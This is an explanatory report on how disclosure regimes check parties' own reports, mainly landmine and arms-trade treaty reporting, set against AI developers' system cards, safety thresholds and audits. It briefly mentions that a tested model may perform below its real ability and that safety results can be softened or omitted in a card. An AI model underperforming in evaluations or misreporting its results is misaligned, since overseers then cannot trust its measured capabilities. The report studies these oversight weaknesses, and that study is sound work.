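# Self-reporting and independent verification in AI safety disclosure regimes

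## Self-reports and what it means to verify them

A disclosure regime is a set of rules or promises under which a party regularly reports on its own conduct. Under arms control agreements, governments that give up a weapon have for decades told the other members what they still hold and what they have destroyed. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now publish similar reports on which dangerous abilities they tested a new model for and what they found. Verification means using evidence that the reporting party does not control to find out whether its claims are accurate.

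Two claims from 2026 are examples of self-reports. Cambodia belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, and its mine action authority declared that the country does not produce, stockpile or deploy anti-personnel mines. The state news agency, AKP, published the declaration in a bulletin, *Cambodia Reaffirms Mine Ban Commitments Following Reported Mine Discovery near Thai Border*. In July, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the card that Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. It also placed the model's chemical and biological abilities in category CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and below CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

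Cambodia's flat denial is harder to find in its treaty report. In Cambodia's *Reporting Formats for Article 7* (2026), the same authority answered "not applicable" under stockpiles, based on what the army and the national police had said, and offered "no additional information" on production facilities. Canada's *Article 7 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2026) refers readers to earlier reports for its entry on factories, and Türkiye (2026) ticked a box marked "unchanged". This is because the treaty requires a member to describe the status of its programmes for converting or closing mine factories but has no heading for a plain statement that it makes no mines, so readers have to infer that from very little.

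Before believing Cambodia, a reader would want someone to have inspected the army's depots, any workshop that handles explosives, and the mines found near the border. The Cambodian authority judged that these mines are very likely left over from past wars. Thailand accused Cambodia of using mines during the 2025 fighting, according to Mine Action Review's *Cambodia*, an assessment by an outside monitoring project. The accusation concerns use, not production, but it leaves the reader with conflicting claims from two governments.

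To believe Anthropic, a reader would need to know what tasks the testers set, how long the model could work on them, what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and whether they tested the same model the public got. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" in one passage to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a model without a limit may get further with a task than one that must stop at a million. An outside reader would have had little chance of noticing the error.

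### The treaties and the AI documents

Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Members may not use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stockpiles, clear mined land and assist victims. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) put the membership at 166 countries on 1 December 2025. By May 2026 the treaty's website showed 161, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

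The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, similarly bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Article 7 of each treaty requires every member to submit a transparency report soon after joining and to update it every year.

In AI, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) produce several kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them; Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is released with a particular model, and in it the developer compares the model's test results with the framework. An incident report notifies an authority or the public that a specified kind of safety failure has occurred. Developers make some of these disclosures voluntarily and others because the law requires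 them.

### Why regimes rely on self-reports

The simplest reason to let a party report on itself is that it already has the information. Japan's *Article 7 Report* (2026) lists, by type and lot number, 541 mines that the defence ministry keeps for permitted purposes such as training. It also lists six that the ministry used up during 2025. The army and the defence procurement agency send the ministry such figures every quarter. An outside body would need access to every depot to compile the same table.

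Inspection costs money and can strain relations between states. In April 1997, while the landmine ban was still a draft, 121 governments met in Bonn to discuss how to police it. Germany had prepared an options paper that included the intrusive checks common in other disarmament treaties. Governments disagreed about the proposals, and the final treaty included little of them.

Secrecy is another obstacle to verification. Few defence ministries want foreigners in their depots, and AI developers have commercial secrets to protect. Some secrecy also has a safety purpose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because publishing those details could help someone do it.

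A self-report is useful even if nobody checks it immediately, because it puts the author on record. *Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged AI developers to move beyond statements of principle and make verifiable claims that others could hold them to. A ministry that reports a count of 541 is in trouble if someone else counts 600, but it wouldn't be if it had written only "we take our obligations seriously".

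The weakness of a self-report is that its author has an interest in the content. A government wants to look law-abiding, and a developer wants to release its model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Honest reports can also be wrong, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of warnings and developers do not fully understand the risks of the systems they build.

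The same difficulty arises when the accused party investigates itself. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's Committee on Cooperative Compliance has been in dialogue with Sudan since December 2014 about alleged mine use. An investigation board working under Sudan's National Mine Action Center interviewed local people, military commanders and humanitarian organisations, and concluded that nobody had ever used anti-personnel mines in the government-controlled areas it examined. That may be true, but the board's conclusion gives readers who already distrusted the Sudanese government little reason to trust it more.

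Errors in self-reports also carry over into the measures based on them. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), the baseline for the treaty's progress indicators comes from members' Article 7 reports due by 30 April 2025. If those figures are wrong, the official measure of the treaty's progress is wrong too.

### Filing, correctness, completeness and compliance

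People often ask whether a party "reported properly", which runs four questions together.

Filing concerns whether and when a report arrived. Iceland's *Article 7 Report* (2026) is three pages long and, apart from instructions and contact details, consists of ten headings with boxes to tick. Japan's report includes lot numbers, but each counts as one filed report.

A report is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs there. Both terms come from nuclear inspection. An incomplete report is not necessarily dishonest. Cambodia, for example, listed 2,230 areas that may contain mines, and noted beside the table that the full results of a national survey were missing because clashes on the Thai border had interrupted the work.

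A party complies when it does what it promised in the treaty or in its own safety framework. It can fail to comply regardless of the quality of its paperwork. For example, Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* includes the allegation that Ukraine, a treaty member, uses, produces and stockpiles mines.

An invented case shows how the four differ. Varland joined the Mine Ban Treaty long ago, and its deadline for destroying its stockpile has passed. On 20 April it files its report on time, listing 400 mines that the army keeps for training in a single depot. An inspector goes there and counts 400, so what the report says is correct. However, the report is incomplete, because the border police have another 9,000 mines in a warehouse that nobody at the foreign ministry thought to ask about.

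The following year the ministry learns of the warehouse and lists it. Varland's report is now on time, correct and complete, but it also shows that Varland has broken the ban on stockpiling, because it should have destroyed those 9,000 mines. A neighbour that owns no mines and never files a report would comply with the ban but break the duty to report.

The same thing can happen with a system card. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that solves more than half of 40 dangerous tasks. On launch day it publishes a card stating that the new model solved 12 in testing, which is true. The card omits a later pre-launch run in which engineers gave the model better tools and it solved 26. A reader who confirms the figure of 12 has established its correctness, but would be wrong to conclude that the developer kept its promise.

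To check that a self-report is correct, a verifier can start from the items its author listed. Checking that it is complete means searching for anything the author left out, which is usually harder and has no natural stopping point.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

Writers on AI use "verification", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, but the differences matter to anyone deciding how much a given check is worth. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. One of their examples is a figure for the computing power used to train a model. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation operating it, and use "assessment" for either or both.

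By these definitions, much of a system card is evaluation, often done by the developer. When Anthropic gives its model a biology test, readers learn what Anthropic concluded from the results. Verification starts when somebody else repeats the test, examines the raw records, or finds other evidence that bears on the claim.

This is why the definition needs the condition about control. If the developer selects every document a checker sees, the developer's interest still influences the check. Control is a matter of degree. An auditor inside a company works with the company's records and probably on its computers, so the practical test is whether the auditor can choose what to look at and notice when something is missing.

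An outsider can also evaluate a model without verifying any claim. Brundage and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government institutes that test models before release. Their testers found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. This work is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a particular sentence in the system card is true.

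In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. A third-party audit of a frontier developer would combine verification with evaluation, against stated criteria and with access to non-public information. Audits vary in depth, and on the proposed four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, only the top step would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

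Japan's figure of 541 mines is a more tangible example. To verify it, someone would take the list to the depots and compare lot numbers. An auditor would also check whether the ministry's quarterly counting procedure would catch a missing mine. The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing body that does either.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Landmine reporting has a long record, which makes it a useful guide for AI reporting, but the two differ in several ways.

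A state can leave a treaty, as the five European members did, but a company must follow the law of the country where it operates, and a regulator with the right powers can demand its files. However, mines injure people and lie in fields where monitors can go and ask questions, while a developer may run a dangerous system only inside its own offices. Companies also compete for customers, and Brundage and colleagues worry that a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

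Mines can be counted, more or less, although the count depends on how a mine is defined. Cambodia reported 1,725 items kept for training and display, but argued that they do not meet the definition because the operators have removed the fuses and explosive. Anyone can check whether that is true of an item by opening it.

Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is a matter of judgment, which inspectors can't check as directly as the contents of a weapons depot. Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card placed its Mythos 5 model below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also said it was uncertain about its finding that Claude Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR's outside review of a later model, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the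 Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case depended on exercises in which human testers judged the model's advice to fall short. Two competent teams could honestly disagree about that judgment. Failing to find an ability is also weaker evidence than finding a depot empty, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have performed below its real ability.

Developers also write their own thresholds, whereas no member of the treaty can change its definition of an anti-personnel mine alone. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy. The earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the new wording concerns a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but anyone comparing "below CB-2" in two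 system cards still has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

Finally, the facts in AI disclosures change faster than those in Article 7 reports. An Article 7 report covers a calendar year, and its facts may barely change in that time. Canada reported for 2025 that its count of the defused mines in two test areas dated from the end of 2022 and had not changed during the year. By contrast, Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, and has since added Sonnet 5.5 to its public summary of safety results. Developers also change the software around a model after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

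## How an Article 7 report is prepared, filed and followed up

A government office, usually the foreign ministry or a national mine action authority, prepares an Article 7 report by collecting figures from the army, the police and the organisations that clear mines. The government sends the report to the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who passes it on to the treaty's other member states. Committees of member states then comment on some of the reports. Nobody visits a depot or a minefield on the treaty's behalf unless a dispute reaches the last stages of Article 8, which covers compliance.

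### What a member has to report

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty lists nine subjects.

| Clause | What the member must report |
| --- | --- |
| (a) | Laws and other national measures that enforce the ban |
| (b) | All stockpiled mines, by type, quantity and, if possible, lot number |
| (c) | Known and suspected mined areas, with as much detail as possible on the mines there and their age |
| (d) | Mines kept or transferred for training or destruction, and the institutions allowed to hold them |
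| (e) | The status of programmes to convert or close mine factories |
| (f) | The status of programmes to destroy stockpiles and clear land, including methods, sites and safety standards |
| (g) | Mines destroyed since the treaty took effect for that member, by type and quantity |
| (h) | Technical details of each type of mine the member has made or holds, with colour photographs |
| (i) | Steps taken to warn the population about mined areas |

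A member must report its stockpile total without qualification. The total covers mines the state owns or possesses and any others under its jurisdiction or control, so it must include any held by the police as well as the army's. For mined areas, the treaty requires locations only "to the extent possible", because governments often have no record of who laid mines where. Anyone checking a report therefore has less reason to excuse a wrong stockpile total than a minefield map that changes after every survey.

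A new member must file its initial report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, then an update by 30 April each year covering the previous calendar year. The Marshall Islands became a member on 1 September 2025, so its initial report was due on 28 February 2026. Angola filed its initial report more than 14 months late. According to the Committee on Article 5 Implementation, the group of member states that follows mine clearance, the treaty took effect for Angola on 1 January 2003 and Angola filed the report on 14 September 2004.

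The treaty specifies what a report must contain but not its layout. In 1999 members agreed on voluntary standard forms, one for each subject. They later added a form for other matters, which many governments use to describe help for mine victims. Members can also use a *Guide to Reporting* and an online reporting tool.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same two deadlines but requires more information. Its members must also report any stockpiles they discover after declaring destruction complete, what they do for victims, how much of their own money they spend on carrying out the treaty, and what aid they give other members. They must name the institutions responsible and give contact details.

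The cluster munitions cover page has eleven boxes for "unchanged". The Cluster Munition Coalition, a network of campaign groups, reminded governments in its *CMC Statement on Transparency* (2025) that a member with nothing new to report need only enter its name and the reporting period, tick the boxes, and write beside each one the year it last updated that subject. Readers can use the year to find the report that contains the information.

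### Who reads the reports

The Mine Ban Treaty has a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which helps governments with their reports and supports the committees that read them. The four committees cover clearance, victim assistance, cooperation between members, and compliance. Each is made up of a few member states that serve in rotation, so the governments reading the reports also have to file their own.

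The committees had little time to review the reports due on 30 April 2025. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025) drew on those that had arrived by 31 May, and the committees presented their preliminary observations in Geneva on 17–20 June. Their recommendations went to the annual Meeting of the States Parties, the treaty's decision-making body, in the first week of December.

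Donors read the reports to find out who needs help and what earlier money achieved, so a poor country with many minefields has a practical reason to file. The Cluster Munition Coalition asked governments how donors could know which countries need assistance without the reports. In the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Review of the Vientiane Action Plan* (2014), the president of that treaty's annual meeting described presentations meant to show governments that a well-argued report could bring them support. The president also complained that the quality of reports varied greatly.

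### Angola's report for 2024

The exchange between Angola and the Committee on Article 5 Implementation shows what this reading involves. Angola reported that in 2024 it had released 5,548,103 square metres of land, meaning that it no longer treated the land as mined. It cancelled 140,430 square metres after a non-technical survey, which relies on records and interviews, and released another 2,381,063 after a technical survey, in which teams physically investigate the ground. Deminers cleared the remaining 3,026,610 square metres. Angola said that this work had destroyed 5,636 anti-personnel mines and that 965 mined areas remained, covering about 57 million square metres.

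The Committee on Article 5 Implementation found "a high degree of clarity" in Angola's account of its remaining areas (*Preliminary Observations on the Implementation of Article 5 by Angola*, 2025). According to a footnote, a state earns this grade by listing every remaining area with its estimated size, its location, and whether the mines there are known or only suspected. The grade therefore describes how detailed the list is, and the Committee had no means of its own to check whether the list was accurate. A country that provides only a summary table gets the lower grade of "some clarity", which Cambodia received (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026).

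The Committee made one substantive criticism, that Angola had released less land than its 2018 work plan projected. It also asked for more information about Angola's national strategy, its clearance standards and the evidence behind its estimate of contamination. These requests went into a tracker with a column for each year up to 2029. In December the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) recommended that Angola identify the precise perimeter of its remaining mined areas, set priorities for clearance, and build a lasting national capacity to deal with mines that turn up later.

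The area of land Angola released almost halved from 2023 to 2024, but the observations did not compare the two years. The 2023 figure was 10,604,144 square metres, according to the Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Preliminary Observations on the Implementation of Article 5 by Angola* (2024). The remaining land would take a little over five years to release at the 2023 pace and more than ten at the 2024 pace.

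This mattered because Angola was asking for more time. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the December meeting agreed unanimously to extend Angola's clearance deadline to 31 December 2030 and called its plan workable. To meet that date, Angola would have to release about 9.5 million square metres a year from 2025. The meeting acknowledged that the plan depends on state budgets and stable foreign funding. It asked Angola to report by 30 April each year on eleven topics, including progress against the plan and money raised, and to submit a revised work plan by 30 April 2028.

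Mine Action Review's *Angola Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), an outside report, gives 963 areas, two fewer than Angola reported, and a total area that differs by about 0.1 per cent. The close match suggests that Angola's arithmetic is sound, but it is weak evidence about conditions on the ground if both counts come from the same national database.

### Common faults and how they show

A careful reader can find some mistakes without leaving a desk. Angola's papers contain a few, partly because they are detailed enough to check.

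The easiest way to check a report is to add up its figures. Angola reported 79 suspected mined areas, but the provincial figures listed in the observations of the Committee on Article 5 Implementation add up to 80. Either Angola or the Committee could have made the error. It hardly matters for clearance, but it suggests that nobody added up the list before publication.

Two documents from the same government can also disagree. Angola reported that it had no mined areas registered in Huambo, Zaire or Benguela, and no known ones in Luanda. In a request for more time submitted the same year, it projected work on mined areas in a group of provinces that included all four. The Committee repeated both statements and did not comment on the conflict. The request may have used older data, but a reader can't tell which version to believe without asking Angola for the date of each.

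Changed units are another common fault, and they usually show up as a sudden jump or fall that no clearance work explains. For example, the Committee counted 39 suspected areas in Moxico, while Mine Action Review counted 34 in Moxico and five in Moxico Leste, because Angola had divided the old province. Anyone comparing only the Moxico figures would think that five suspected areas had disappeared. In cluster munition reports, the total can jump if a ministry counts containers one year and the bomblets inside them the next.

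Reported categories can also be hard to separate. Afghanistan reported releasing 94,782,048 square metres in 2024 and cancelling 79,578,593, but the progress report doesn't make clear whether the second figure is part of the first. If it is, Afghanistan removed about 84 per cent of the released land from its records after a survey, and deminers physically worked on much less land than the total suggests.

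Stale data are harder to spot because the figures look tidy. The warning signs are identical numbers year after year, no date for the last count, and an "unchanged" box that refers to an earlier report also marked "unchanged". For Belarus, the December 2025 progress report gave only a 2023 figure of 4,489 retained mines. An old number may still be right, and if it is dated, as Canada's count of defused mines is, readers at least know how old it is.

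Many of these faults arise because no single office is responsible for the whole report. One ministry updates its section while another sends last year's text, so the parts of the report cover different periods or give different totals. A form may be blank because nobody knew who should fill it in. The progress report lists incomplete data collection across institutions as one of Angola's problems in helping victims. In July 2026 the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) proposed that each member keep a centrally coordinated information system to support its Article 7 reports.

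Sometimes nothing in a report shows that the state lacks a responsible office. Even with consistent totals, current dates and no blank forms, the first report from the invented state of Varland would have left out the border police's mines.

### When a report does not arrive

On 17 March 2025 the Committee on Cooperative Compliance wrote to remind all members of the April reporting deadline, and nine days later it held an online workshop on how to report. Before the December meeting, it wrote again to members that had not filed for one or more years and still had mines to clear, destroy or account for (Committee on Cooperative Compliance, 2025). By 2014 the cluster munitions treaty had a similar system of annual reminders, run by one member state acting as coordinator.

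The treaty has no penalty for failing to report, and letters do not always prompt a report. Tuvalu has owed its initial report since 28 August 2012. According to the progress report, which lists the members that have not filed, Antigua and Barbuda last filed in 2000 and Barbados in 2003. The December 2025 meeting noted that the reporting rate remained low and encouraged members with no remaining obligations to use the simplified tools.

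### When a report is in doubt

The first paragraph of Article 8 sets out a general duty to consult and cooperate, and the Committee on Cooperative Compliance works mostly under it. The Committee informally considers whether an allegation is credible, talks to the government concerned, and suggests steps the government could take. The government itself carries out any investigation. Sudan investigated its own forces under this arrangement.

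Yemen's case shows how a report can be called into question years later. Yemen had reported destroying all its stockpiled mines, but in 2013 it confirmed that its Republican Guard had used anti-personnel mines near Sana'a in 2011. Either the declaration had missed some mines or someone had obtained new ones, and members asked Yemen to find out which. Yemen referred the matter to a military tribunal but later said that security, political and technical problems had halted the proceedings. In November 2024 it told members that no investigation was under way.

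The Committee on Cooperative Compliance questioned Ukraine quickly but learned little. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation, alleged that Ukrainian forces had fired mines into the area around Izium. The Committee wrote to Ukraine within four weeks. Ukraine replied that it had no information to confirm the allegation, repeated this in 2024, and then reported a criminal investigation into unidentified military personnel. The Committee was still asking for updates in mid-2025. In July that year Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members said the treaty does not allow this. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that Ukraine had since acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines.

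Under Article 8, a member can also send another member a formal request for clarification, with its evidence, through the UN Secretary-General. The accused state has 28 days to answer. If that state doesn't answer, or its answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can take the matter to the next Meeting of the States Parties or propose a special meeting, which goes ahead if at least a third of the members agree. In the meantime, either state can ask the Secretary-General to act as an intermediary.

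The Meeting can then send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, by majority vote if necessary. The accused state can also invite a mission at any time without a vote. The experts may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site, unless the host agrees to more. After reading their report, the Meeting can ask the state to correct the problem by a certain date. The cluster munitions treaty has the same 28-day procedure but does not set out rules for missions, so its members would have to design one during a dispute.

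### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

Thailand used the formal procedure in 2025, after mines injured its soldiers on the border with Cambodia. On 24 July Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs instructed its ambassador in New York to notify the Secretary-General that Cambodia had broken the ban and to request clarification under Article 8. On 22 August the ministry (2025) asked for further clarification and attached evidence on four incidents between 16 July and 12 August. The ambassador later showed the Secretary-General a video in which, according to the ministry (2025), Cambodian soldiers armed and planted mines.

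Meanwhile, the Committee on Cooperative Compliance held separate talks with the two governments. Its record dates the first meetings to 20 July but says they followed allegations made on 23 July, so it is unreliable on this point. A larger problem is that Cambodia was one of the Committee's five members. Cambodia is listed as an author of the report on these talks, and the report does not mention Cambodia stepping aside. The clearance committee was more careful. Thailand chaired it that year, but the United Kingdom presented the committee's analysis of Cambodia's request for a longer clearance deadline.

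Cambodia denied laying any new mines. Thailand found Cambodia's answer unsatisfactory, and on 1 December submitted more evidence and asked about two new incidents. At the meeting that week, the Delegation of Thailand (2025) said that Article 8 had never been used before. That can only refer to the formal procedure, since the consultations with Sudan had begun in 2014. The claim comes from a party to the dispute, and nothing in the meeting's final report confirms or contradicts it.

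On 5 December Thailand's foreign minister asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission, according to The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban*. The Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority also called for a cooperative, evidence-based inquiry in its *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8* (2025). MGR Online's Thai-language report, *เขมรดิ้น! “สีหศักดิ์” แถลงกลางที่ประชุมออตตาวา* (2025), has a headline hostile to Cambodia but records the Cambodian delegate's proposal to form an investigation team immediately.

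Despite this, the members did not send a mission. The final report records that they "took note" of the Committee's talks, a briefing on the Secretary-General's activities, and the views of both governments. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's summary of the meeting lists the two delegations' statements and replies, but no decision to investigate. The Secretary-General could help arrange a mission, but it needed either the Meeting's authorisation or an invitation from Cambodia.

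The wording of Article 8 may have made agreement harder. It lets experts gather information in places under the accused state's jurisdiction or control, but Thailand said that Cambodia had planted the mines on Thai territory. Thailand's delegation argued that the drafters had not had such a case in mind. Thailand could still have let experts onto its side of the border, but an inquiry that both states trusted would have needed access to both sides of the border.

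In June 2026 the Thai army took a 13-member team of Thai representatives and observers from other South-East Asian countries to the border. The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026) reports that the team received a briefing on the alleged mine use. The tour was led by a party to the dispute and was not an Article 8 mission. In November the Landmine Monitor, an annual civil-society report, still described mine use in the area as reported but not confirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

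## What a submission rate does and does not show

A submission rate is the number of reports filed divided by the number due in a given period. It measures only filing, and it depends on which reports are counted.

In December 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members. Two had joined too recently for their initial reports to be due. Of the other 164, all but Tuvalu had filed one, a submission rate above 99 per cent. The rate for annual updates is much lower. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's progress report, 79 of the 163 members required to send an update in 2025 had done so, or 48 per cent.

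Both rates are accurate. The rate for initial reports is cumulative, so a state that filed once in 2000 will always count as having filed. It shows that nearly every member has at some time declared what it held. The annual rate resets each year and shows that about half of the members are keeping their declarations up to date.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar gap in its 2026 figures. Its *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) reports that five of its 112 members still owed an initial report on 30 April 2026, two of them since 2011. More than 95 per cent had therefore filed one, but only 49 members (44 per cent) met that day's deadline for annual updates.

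### Which states file

The Mine Ban Treaty's progress report also lists which members are clearing land, which keep mines for training, and so on. Matching those lists against the 79 filers gives a different rate for each group. Some states belong to several groups.

| Members of the Mine Ban Treaty | Filed an update in 2025 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All that owed one | 79 of 163 | 48% |
| Still clearing mined land | 26 of 34 | 76% |
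| Not clearing mined land | 53 of 129 | 41% |
| Keeping mines for training and other permitted purposes | 36 of 58 | 62% |
| No law to enforce the ban on record | 6 of 41 | 15% |
| Past the deadline for destroying their stockpile | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Leaving the treaty | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Eight countries with mines in the ground sent no update, although such countries have more to report than others and, because donors read the reports, more to gain by filing. The eight were Burkina Faso, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Niger, Nigeria and Palestine. Burkina Faso was then on the committee that reads other states' reports on help for mine victims.

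A government that submits no update may still have given the other members information. Four of the eight had asked the December 2025 meeting for more time to clear their land, and their requests included work plans. Ethiopia's plan covered surveys of 147 mined areas measuring about 125 million square metres, according to *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), a set of progress indicators from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. That is more than twice the area Angola had left to clear.

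The usual excuse for the low rate among the other members, that they have nothing to report, is true of only some of them. The progress report counts 49 members whose only remaining duty is to send the annual update. But 84 updates were missing, so even if none of those 49 members had filed, states with other duties still to fulfil owed at least 35 of the missing updates. Those duties range from clearing minefields to passing a law.

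The 15 per cent rate is partly circular, because the group consists of states that have never reported either a law to enforce the ban or that their existing laws are enough, and a state that doesn't file can't report either one. Some of these states may have adequate laws. When a member of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention has mines to destroy but sends no report on its progress, the convention's compliance committee is supposed to raise the matter with that state.

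The two states past their stockpile deadline, Greece (March 2008) and Ukraine (June 2010), both filed in 2025. So did Sudan and Yemen, which the progress indicators list with Ukraine as the three states with alleged or known breaches of the ban itself. These states may have filed because states under suspicion get letters and questions every year, while a small island state that never owned a mine gets a reminder. A high submission rate in a group can therefore reflect the attention its members receive, and is not evidence that they comply.

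All five European states that were leaving the treaty also filed their reports, which they still owed until they left. UN News (2025) reported that they were leaving because of the security situation after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A reader could not have told from the filing figures that they were leaving.

Their departure will lower the rate. Without them, the 2025 figures would have been 74 updates out of 158, or 47 per cent, even though the remaining members had behaved no differently. Other changes also affect which states are counted. By June 2026 Croatia had finished clearing its land and Lebanon had joined the treaty, according to a statement by the Norwegian humanitarian organisation NPA, *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026). DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges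 treaty adherence* (2026) put the membership at 162 that month. The fairest way to compare 2025 with 2026 is to count only the states that owed an update in both years.

Official rates can also contain mistakes. The progress indicators give a rate of 63 per cent for members that have stockpiles to destroy, land to clear or retained mines to account for, but the note to that figure lists 50 filers out of 76 states, which is 66 per cent. One of the 50, Bolivia, isn't on any of the progress report's lists of states with such duties. The error is small, but a careless reader could mistake a three-point change the next year for progress.

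### From a filed report to a corroborated one

A submitted report can still be of little use. Ideally it arrives on time, covers every subject that applies to the state, and uses the same units and categories as the year before, so that readers can see what changed. Outside evidence should also corroborate it. Some reports fail at each of these steps, so fewer remain after each one, and most published rates count reports only at the early steps.

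The table below shows the funnel for two treaties. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international trade in conventional weapons, and its members report their exports and imports by 31 May each year. The figures come from different years, and dashes mark steps the counts do not cover.

| Step | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Arms Trade Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due | 111 members in 2025, six of which still owed an initial report | 115 reports on trade in 2025 |
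| Filed | 62 by 29 August 2025 (56% of members) | 70 by 27 August 2026 (61%); 68% of members for 2024 |
| On time | 49 by 30 April 2026 (44%) | — |
| Complete | — | 23% of members filed a sufficiently detailed report for 2024 |
| Comparable with last year | — | — |
| Corroborated | — | — |

The Cluster Munition Coalition calculated the 56 per cent in the first row from the whole membership. Excluding the six states that had never filed an initial report, and so had nothing to update, raises the rate to 59 per cent for the same 62 reports. The lower figure is better for judging how much of the membership readers know about, and the higher one for judging whether states keep reporting once they have started.

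A submission rate also depends on when the reports are counted, because late reports raise it. The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had received 49 reports by the 2026 deadline and 52 by 18 May, and more were still arriving in July. The convention's review document gives the number of timely reports in the 2025 cycle as 63, but that figure probably includes late reports. The Coalition had counted only 62 reports by the end of August that year, so 63 cannot have arrived by the April deadline.

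For the same reason, the Arms Trade Treaty's filing rate may not have fallen from 68 per cent for 2024 to 61 per cent for 2025. The 2025 figure is from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a count made for the treaty's secretariat three months after the deadline. The 2024 figure is from campaigners who used their own cut-off date, which may have given late reports longer to arrive.

The Arms Trade Treaty's figures drop most when reports are assessed for completeness. Control Arms, a campaign group that runs a monitoring project called the ATT Monitor, analysed the reports on 2024. Its *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) records that only 23 per cent of members had filed a report detailed enough to count as "meaningfully transparent". About two in three of the reports filed by the cut-off date therefore failed the group's test. How much detail is enough is a judgement, and a more lenient reader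 would have passed more reports, but they would not all be equally useful by any plausible standard.

A submission rate can include reports that the public cannot read. By August 2026, 94 of the 116 states required to file an initial report under the Arms Trade Treaty had done so, or 81 per cent. According to Nijs, 23 of those reports are not public, so outsiders can read initial reports from only 71 states, or 61 per cent of those required to file. The secretariat is right to count confidential reports as filed, but researchers and journalists cannot use them.

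Reports can be compared from year to year less often than the filing figures suggest. Suppose a government reports licensing the export of 1,000 rifles one year and shipping 600 the next. Both figures may be accurate, but they do not show that exports fell by 400, because a licence permits a sale that may never take place. Control Arms found that more states distinguished licensed from actual transfers in their reports on 2024 than in those on 2023, so this problem is getting smaller.

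The Cluster Munition Coalition complained in April 2025 that cluster munition reports often give inaccurate numbers and that the way governments fill them in prevents comparison over time. It recommended more structured forms, ideally shared between treaties. The number of states using a revised reporting form has since grown from 24 to 46. A common form makes the right number easier to find, but a ministry can still count something different each year.

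None of these counts measures the last step, corroboration. Outside monitors do much of that work. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), produced by the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, describes their monitoring project as the "de facto monitoring regime" for both weapons treaties. The monitors rely heavily on the states' own reports for data, so missing or vague reports make corroboration harder.

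### Blank reports, ticked boxes and very old reports

A cluster munitions report counts as filed even if it is only a cover page with every box marked "unchanged". That is reasonable as long as the earlier report contains the information. Without the new filing, readers would not have an official's confirmation that last year's figures still hold.

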